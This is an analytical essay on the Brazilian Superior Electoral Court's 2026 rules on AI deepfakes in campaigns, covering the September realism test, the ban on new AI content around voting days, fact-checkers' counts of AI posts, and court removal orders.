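Aranha seems to have taken a middle position. She was not among the two judges who opposed limiting the ban to electoral advertising, but she voted against Flávio Bolsonaro on the outcome. The most likely explanation is that she accepted the limit and thought this video was electoral advertising.

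Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Ferreira had joined the unanimous Fortaleza judgment less than four months earlier. Toffoli had not sat in that case, which Cármen Lúcia heard as president. The majority needed the vote of Toffoli, a Lula appointee, though critics could easily see the vote as partisan because Jair Bolsonaro had appointed both Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the STF.

### Applying the test to four clips

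The table compares the Fortaleza reading with the September test. It assumes that each clip is meant to help or harm a candidate.

| Clip | Under the Fortaleza reading | Under the September test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoonish AI satire | Banned | Not a deepfake; needs a label |
| Realistic clip with an AI label | Banned | Probably still banned in electoral advertising |
| Realistic clip shown at a party event, then reposted online | Banned | Showing it may be lawful; reposting it depends on the context |
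| Realistic cloned voice, used with consent | Banned | Still banned in electoral advertising; probably allowed in an internal party message |

The clearest change concerns cartoons. A video of two candidates as talking vegetables could not pass for a real recording, so the deepfake ban no longer applies to it. The campaign must still label the video, and the general ban on harmful falsehoods still applies. If the video used a realistic cloned voice, the deepfake ban would probably apply again, because the definition includes voice as well as image.

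Leitão might have escaped his fine under this test. If the celebrity video was as crude as his lawyers claimed, it was not a deepfake by the September definition. It apparently had no AI label, but the resolution sets no express fine for omitting one. Any fine would then have needed another basis, such as the general ban on falsehoods.

The labelled clip is harder to classify. As reported, the definition covers content that simulates a real recording, and a label does not make a face less realistic. On the day of the judgment, Correio do Povo expected the court to maintain the ban even for labelled material (*TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais*). Mendonça's proposal is more favourable to labels, since a prominent and continuous notice could prevent a false impression of authenticity. His order in the football case also allowed reposting with a label. A careful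 campaign lawyer would still have advised against using the labelled clip.

Whether reposting the clip from the party event counts as advertising depends largely on who reposts it and why. It plainly does if a campaign puts the clip on Instagram during the official campaign with the candidate's number and a request for votes, but not if a newspaper shows ten seconds of it in a report on the convention. A supporter who posts the whole clip with a heart is somewhere in between. The ruling's four factors, which the supporter may not know about, do not settle that case.

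A candidate who has lost her voice would take a risk if she used a clone of it in an advertisement, even though the message would be hers, because the resolution bans deepfakes "even with authorization" and none of the reported conditions changes that wording. Marques, the University of Brasília researcher, argued in July that nothing prevented people from generating avatars of themselves. His view may be sensible policy, but it does not fit the resolution's text. The TSE could make an exception for a candidate's own voice without legalising invented endorsements.

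The realism condition reduces but does not remove the conflict between the labelling duty and the deepfake ban. Cartoons and other stylised material can now be lawful with a label. But the ruling kept fictional people in the definition, so a realistic AI-generated actor in a labelled advertisement may still be a deepfake.

In February, before these rulings, *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, by Coura, Liz and Gomes, criticised the resolution for treating similar content differently. They pointed out that generative AI can now produce from scratch what deepfake software used to make by altering an existing video. The September wording covers content that AI has "produced or manipulated", so the method should no longer matter.

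### An order against Flávio Bolsonaro

On 22 September, three weeks after ruling not to punish the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro, the TSE ordered him to delete a deepfake video or face a fine, according to TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). The video linked Lula's son Fábio Luís, known as Lulinha, to the diversion of money from the INSS, Brazil's social security agency.

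The order is consistent with the September test. With the first round 12 days away, a presidential candidate could hardly present an attack on his opponent's son as a message to party members. The order also shows that the court had not abandoned the ban. But because the attack was so clearly advertising, the order gives little guidance on labelled clips or reposts from party events.

Most of the harder cases were likely to reach the regional courts first. In late September, Archegas reported novel interpretations and difficulties, which suggests that courts applying the test had not yet reached uniform decisions. This is unsurprising, because 27 courts had to judge realism within days of learning that it mattered.

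### Room for satire and a way round the ban

The best argument for the September test is that the Fortaleza reading banned too much. Courts could fine a candidate for a joke that fooled nobody, and platforms, which can share the liability, had a reason to delete similar jokes. The realism condition gives comedians and campaigns some freedom to joke and focuses the courts on videos that voters could mistake for evidence.

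It also creates new disputes. A face that looks false on a television may look real on a phone, especially after messaging apps have compressed the video several times. Campaigns will argue that their videos are obviously artificial, and opponents will cite comments from people who believed them. But as the tools improve, fewer fakes will be crude by accident, and the exemption will increasingly cover only deliberate stylisation, which seems about right for a rule meant to protect satire.

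The advertising condition is the greater danger. A party can show a realistic simulation at an internal event, stream it and let supporters spread the clips, gaining much of the benefit of an advertisement while its lawyers maintain that it was addressing its members. Judges could prevent this by treating every deliberate reposting to the general public as a separate act of advertising. The ruling allows this approach because it makes audience and context relevant. The party could still show the video to members at its convention, but the campaign could not use it online.

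The gap had little further use for conventions in 2026, because the legal period for holding them had ended on 5 August, nearly four weeks before the ruling. It is also harder to argue during the official campaign that a candidate's public video is not electoral advertising. If the one-vote majority behind the convention exception survives the changes in the court's membership, the exception will matter more in 2028, when Brazil elects its mayors and thousands of local parties hold conventions.

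## AI content in the campaign and the ban around voting days

The September ruling narrowed the definition of a deepfake, but a stricter rule applied around each voting day. The TSE added this rule in March as Paragraph 3-A of Article 9-B. It forbids new AI content showing candidates or public figures, even a correctly labelled cartoon, from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it.

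### What the ban covers

During this period nobody may publish, republish or pay to boost material made or altered with AI or equivalent technology that uses the image, voice or *manifestação* of a candidate or public figure. *Manifestação* means a statement or expression, so the ban may extend to a written quotation that a chatbot invented. The ban also covers still pictures, which the deepfake paragraph leaves out.

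The resolution does not define a public figure. A famous singer, a former president and the TSE's judges clearly qualify, but a candidate's brother or a local influencer might not. This ban does not seem to cover invented people, although the deepfake ban does.

The change was small for paid posts. Boselli and colleagues point out that a 2024 rule already prohibited paid boosting of online electoral advertising from 48 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. The new paragraph extends this period by a day for boosted AI content, so it mainly affects unpaid posts.

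The ban expressly applies even to content that is labelled and meets the article's other requirements. This makes sense if the concern is timing as well as deception. A labelled AI video can present a new accusation on the Saturday night before the vote, and viewers cannot tell from the label whether the accusation is true.

The resolution does not define "new", which is the hardest word to interpret. It could mean content made during the ban, content the public had not seen before the ban began, or any fresh post, including a repost of an old clip. In his vote, which the TSE published with the resolution, Nunes Marques said the aim was to exclude "unwanted surprises" from the most critical period of the election. That aim favours the second reading, under which "new" would include a video that a campaign made in September and held back until the last Saturday, but not one that had already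 been online for a month.

The table applies the paragraph to some invented posts.

| Posted on Saturday 3 October | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A labelled AI cartoon of a candidate, never shown before | Yes |
| A realistic AI video of a candidate, made in September but held back | Yes, if "new" means new to the public |
| A supporter's repost of an AI video that has been online since September | Unclear |
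| A shorter cut of that video with a different caption | Unclear, but a stronger case than the plain repost |
| A real speech whose sound the campaign has cleaned up with AI | Unclear, since the exemption for such improvements concerns labels |
| An AI-made pensioner who praises a candidate | Probably not, if the video shows no real public figure |
| Real footage with a false caption | No, but other rules apply |

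The cleaned-up speech is the most troubling case for honest campaigns, because phones and editing programs now use AI routinely. A literal reading of "altered" by AI would cover much ordinary video. A judge would probably not read the word that broadly, but a campaign could not be sure of that the day before the vote.

Under paragraph 4 of the same article, a provider must remove the content immediately, on its own initiative or when a court orders it. A breach can also lead to an inquiry under the clause that treats deepfakes as an abuse of power. X planned to restrict Grok during the ban, while OpenAI planned no measures beyond its usual safeguards.

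### The exact hours

The paragraph counts both periods from the end of the vote (*término do pleito*), and O Popular (2026) explained the rule the same way. However, Yuge (2026), in *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação*, counted the 72 hours back from the opening of the polls. The table gives the window under each reading, based on the voting hours used throughout Brazil since 2022, which are 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Brasília time regardless of the local time zone.

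| Start of the 72 hours | First round | Runoff | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted back from the close of voting | Thursday 1 October, 5 p.m., to Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. | Thursday 22 October, 5 p.m., to Monday 26 October, 5 p.m. | 96 hours |
| Counted back from the opening of the polls | Thursday 1 October, 8 a.m., to Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. | Thursday 22 October, 8 a.m., to Monday 26 October, 5 p.m. | 105 hours |

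The readings differ by nine hours, all on Thursday, 1 October. A new AI cartoon of an opponent that a campaign posted at noon that day was lawful if the ban is counted back from the close of voting, but unlawful if it is counted back from the opening.

The wording supports the later start, because "the end of the vote" applies to both the 72 hours and the 24. Nunes Marques's vote fits either reading, since he spoke of 72 hours before and 24 hours after "the vote". A cautious campaign would have stopped posting AI content on Wednesday night. Platforms had more reason to worry, because starting removals early would have meant taking down lawful posts, and starting late could have made them share liability for illegal ones.

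The 24 hours after the vote match Article 240 of the Electoral Code, an older rule that bans rallies and political advertising on radio and television from 48 hours before an election to 24 hours after it. That day also covers the count, when a fake video of a candidate conceding defeat or a judge admitting fraud could do serious harm.

### The argument about timing

Nunes Marques did not explain what he meant by unwanted surprises. The obvious argument is that nobody can answer a false video released just before the vote. Suppose a fake appears at 9 p.m. on the Saturday. The candidate has 11 hours before the polls open to learn of it, deny it and reach the people who saw it, and her free slots on television and radio have already ended. Even if a judge quickly ordered the video's removal, copies would remain in private chats, and people who had seen it would not learn from the order that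 it was false.

Boselli and colleagues presume that the court had a case from Argentina in mind. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that Silvia Lospennato, a candidate from his own party, had withdrawn. The simulated Macri then asked people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni. The announcement was entirely false, and voters who believed it had a reason to change their vote that same day.

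*TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports that Azevedo Marques, a member of the court, said in June that generative AI had made the electoral courts' work harder. He argued for preventive mechanisms against deepfakes and the manipulation of voters.

The voting-period ban is simpler to apply than the deepfake rule. That is a better reason for having a second ban than the Macri video, which would have been illegal in Brazil on any day of the campaign. Under the deepfake rule, a moderator has to decide whether a clip is realistic and whether it counts as electoral advertising. Under the voting-period ban, the main questions are whether the clip is AI-made, shows a public figure and is new. This could avoid a good deal of argument in the last hours before voting.

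### The objections to the ban

In criticism published in March by Article 19's Brazilian office and its partners, Boselli and colleagues argued that the new paragraph might forbid only what the deepfake ban already forbade all year, since that ban covered the image or voice of any person, even a fictional one. They thought the court had probably meant to prohibit all synthetic content around voting days as a precaution, including lawful and labelled content, but they found the wording unclear.

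The September ruling largely answered the point about overlap by limiting the deepfake ban to realistic material. The voting-period ban then clearly covered otherwise lawful content, such as a labelled cartoon. But this strengthens a different objection, that the ban silences people who have deceived nobody. A satirist may publish an AI caricature of the president on Wednesday but not on Friday, when public attention is highest. A candidate for state deputy who makes cheap videos with an AI version of herself also can't use them in the final days, while a rival who can pay a film crew is unaffected.

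One reply is that the restriction is short and applies to a technique, not an opinion. A satirist can still draw the same caricature by hand, and a candidate can record herself on a phone. AI content from earlier in the campaign may stay online. Brazil also had quiet periods long before AI, and Article 240 prohibits even truthful rallies on the day before a vote.

This reply is fairly strong for campaigns, which can plan around a known date, but weaker for journalists. A newspaper that shows part of a fake on Saturday in order to debunk it is republishing new synthetic content, and paragraph 3-A has no express exception for journalism. The newspaper could argue that the paragraph does not cover its report, because the paragraph is part of an article on electoral advertising and the report is not advertising. However, a platform's automatic filter would not account for that argument.

 

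The ban could also lead platforms to remove genuine recordings, because automatic AI detectors still make many errors, as Boselli and colleagues note in discussing the burden of proof. If a real recording of a candidate taking a bribe appeared on the Saturday before the vote and a platform mistook it for AI, it would probably stay offline until the polls closed.

The ban also depends on people's willingness to obey it. A campaign that labels its cartoons will stop posting them on Thursday, but the ban does little to deter someone who forges a confession, because that person has already accepted the risk of breaking a more serious rule.

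### What the monitors counted

Most of the available figures come from Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation. Its first count covered 16 to 26 August, the first 11 days of the campaign. According to Correio do Brasil's *IA é usada sem identificação em contas oficiais de candidatos* (2026), Lupa collected 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps and found that 282 of them used AI. Most of the 282 were deepfakes in the everyday sense. Lula appeared in 115 items and Flávio Bolsonaro in 56.

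In 11 days, official accounts posted at least 37 AI items without a label. Cristina Tardáguila, Lupa's founder, stressed that the accounts were not anonymous. These posts are the clearest breaches in the count because the person responsible is known. The figure is a minimum, though it may seem small given that Brazil had almost 21,000 candidates.

By the eve of the first round, Lupa's VigIA project had analysed 920 items that used AI, of which 554 were deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026). Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026) reported that only 371 of the 920, about 40%, had a label. Agência Brasil's *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) noted that ordinary users had posted a large share of the items. On the day before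 the runoff, The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) put the total since 16 August at 1,423, with 54% unlabelled.

| Lupa's count | Period | AI items | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 16 to 26 August | 282 | At least 37 unlabelled items on official accounts |
| Before the first round | First 40 days of the campaign | 920 | 60% unlabelled |
| Before the runoff | 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | 54% unlabelled |

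If Lupa used the same method for its last two counts, labelling improved. About 549 of the first 920 items (60%) had no label, compared with about 768 of all 1,423. This means that about 219 of the 503 items added later (44%) were unlabelled. Campaigns and platforms may have become more careful, but labelled content is easier to find, so a change in how Lupa searched could also explain the difference.

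The number of new items also seems to have fallen, from about 23 a day in the first 40 days to about 17 a day afterwards. This comparison is less certain, because *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (Caniato, 2026) gives the period for the first 900 or so items as two months, not 40 days. Most candidates also stopped campaigning after 4 October, when the elections for Congress and the state legislatures ended, so a fall would be weak evidence about the effect of the AI rules.

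These totals do not measure how many posts were illegal. Lupa counts any simulation of a real person as a deepfake, while the TSE's September test also requires the content to be realistic and to be electoral advertising. A missing label is not always a breach either, because the labelling duty applies to advertising. At least 183 of the 554 deepfakes had no label, since only 371 items in total were labelled.

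The totals also do not measure how common AI content was. The August count began with suspicious material, so the 90% AI share applies only to what Lupa examined. Facebook accounted for 202 occurrences and Instagram for 62, which may reflect where Lupa looked as well as where people posted. Monitors can see messages in open groups or those forwarded to them, but not most family chats. They also miss fakes good enough to escape suspicion, which may be the most harmful.

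A separate project, the Observatório IA nas Eleições, covered the months before the campaign. Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* reported 112 items that artificially reproduced Lula's image or voice, about a quarter of the total, which implies roughly 450 items overall. These figures should not be added to Lupa's because they come from an earlier period and a different collection.

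### AI-made voters on TikTok

The case with the best figures on reach began before the official campaign. Aos Fatos, another fact-checking organisation, found at least 50 TikTok videos of simulated street interviews and testimonials about Lula or Flávio Bolsonaro, with AI-generated reporters and voters. *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one in which a reporter asks several young people how they will vote, and all of them answer Lula. In another, an elderly woman says she will vote for Bolsonaro because Brazil needs renewal.

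By 17 August the videos had 7.4 million views, an average of about 148,000 each. Nine of them (18%) had nothing to indicate that the people were AI-made. On 21 August TikTok said it had removed all the videos that Aos Fatos had identified, for breaking its rules on edited media and AI content. Most of the audience had probably seen them by then.

Experts told Aos Fatos that electoral law forbids AI-generated fictional characters, but that it is harder to hold anyone responsible when the makers have no apparent link to a campaign. The voting-period ban probably would not have covered a similar video posted on the Saturday before the vote, because an invented voter is neither a candidate nor a public figure. Yet such videos can suggest that ordinary people all favour one candidate, which a fake speech cannot do.

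Their aim was also common. Two days after the first round, Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) reported that the campaign's most frequent use of AI had been deepfakes that simulated support for a candidate, some with millions of views.

### Removal orders before each round

In late August, Mendonça ordered the removal of the video for which he proposed his definition of a deepfake. The video linked Flávio Bolsonaro to the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to *Mendonça manda remover deepfake que associa Flávio a Vorcaro* (Abrão, 2026). On 22 September, the court ordered Bolsonaro to delete the video about Lula's son. The two orders protected opposite sides, and both came well before the ban began.

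Agência Brasil's *TSE manda retirar post falso sobre uso de droga em ato pró-Lula* (2026) reported on 13 October that, between the rounds, one of the court's judges had ordered the removal of posts about drug use at a rally for Lula on Avenida Paulista, in São Paulo. The posts used no AI, only a real video from another occasion. An AI detector would not have flagged the video, and the voting-period ban would not have applied even on the morning of the vote. The general rule against decontextualised facts covers such a post, though only after somebody establishes where the video came from.

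The largest of these orders came on Wednesday 21 October, four days before the runoff. Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reported that Nunes Marques suspended 20 posts against Lula. The order covered posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies from his party, Gustavo Gayer, Mário Frias and Gilvan da Federal, and barred all four from reposting them. Lula's campaign had alleged that members of Congress were sharing deepfakes in an organised way and that anonymous posts created a false impression that most people rejected Lula.

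The complaint cited 32 profiles with 1.4 million followers and 23,800 publications. These numbers measure the size of the accounts, not how many people saw the 20 posts. Some people follow several of the accounts, many followers never see a given post, and shares can spread a post far beyond the accounts' followers.

The voting-period ban began the next afternoon, but it would probably not have removed these posts, because they were already online and therefore not "new". Lula's campaign needed the order to have them taken down. One order cannot settle whether Nunes Marques would favour Flávio Bolsonaro, as some suspected, but here he acted against Bolsonaro when doing so could have hurt Bolsonaro's candidacy.

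It is hard to tell from a handful of orders how many complaints the electoral courts received, how many they upheld or how long the platforms took to comply. At the start of September, more than 50 cases depended on the definition of a deepfake, so the total number of cases must be higher. The companies' own moderation figures were not due until their December reports, and the ordinance does not require a separate figure for the two ban periods.

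### Whether the fakes changed votes

Lupa and Aos Fatos counted the AI content they found and, in the TikTok case, its views. They did not measure what viewers believed or how they voted, so their counts are not evidence that AI content affected the result. The 7.4 million views also do not represent 7.4 million voters, because one person can account for several views and some viewers are too young to vote. Many of the others had already chosen a candidate.

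How often each candidate appeared in the AI items doesn't show how the fakes affected the vote either. Lula appeared in about twice as many items as Flávio Bolsonaro in August and won the runoff, but he might have won by more without the fakes. Some of the items may also have been meant to help him, as the invented young voters on TikTok were.

Lula won by about 4.4 million votes, so about 2.2 million of his voters would have had to choose Bolsonaro instead to reverse the result. AI content alone seems unlikely to have changed that many votes, but a smaller shift could have decided a close race for governor or deputy, where fewer journalists were checking videos.

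Researchers could test beliefs more directly by asking a sample of voters whether they believed a few false claims spread through AI videos, then comparing people who had seen the videos with similar people who had not. The comparison would still be difficult, because social networks show political videos to the people most likely to agree with them. Assigning the videos at random would solve this problem, but showing voters convincing fakes during a campaign would be hard to justify, even with a correction afterwards.

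The effect of the ban is easier to study. If Lupa's records include the time of each post, researchers could compare posts from before and after 5 p.m. on the two Thursdays, separating official accounts from anonymous ones. If posts fell sharply only on official accounts, that would suggest the ban had restrained the campaigns that labelled their content but not the forgers.
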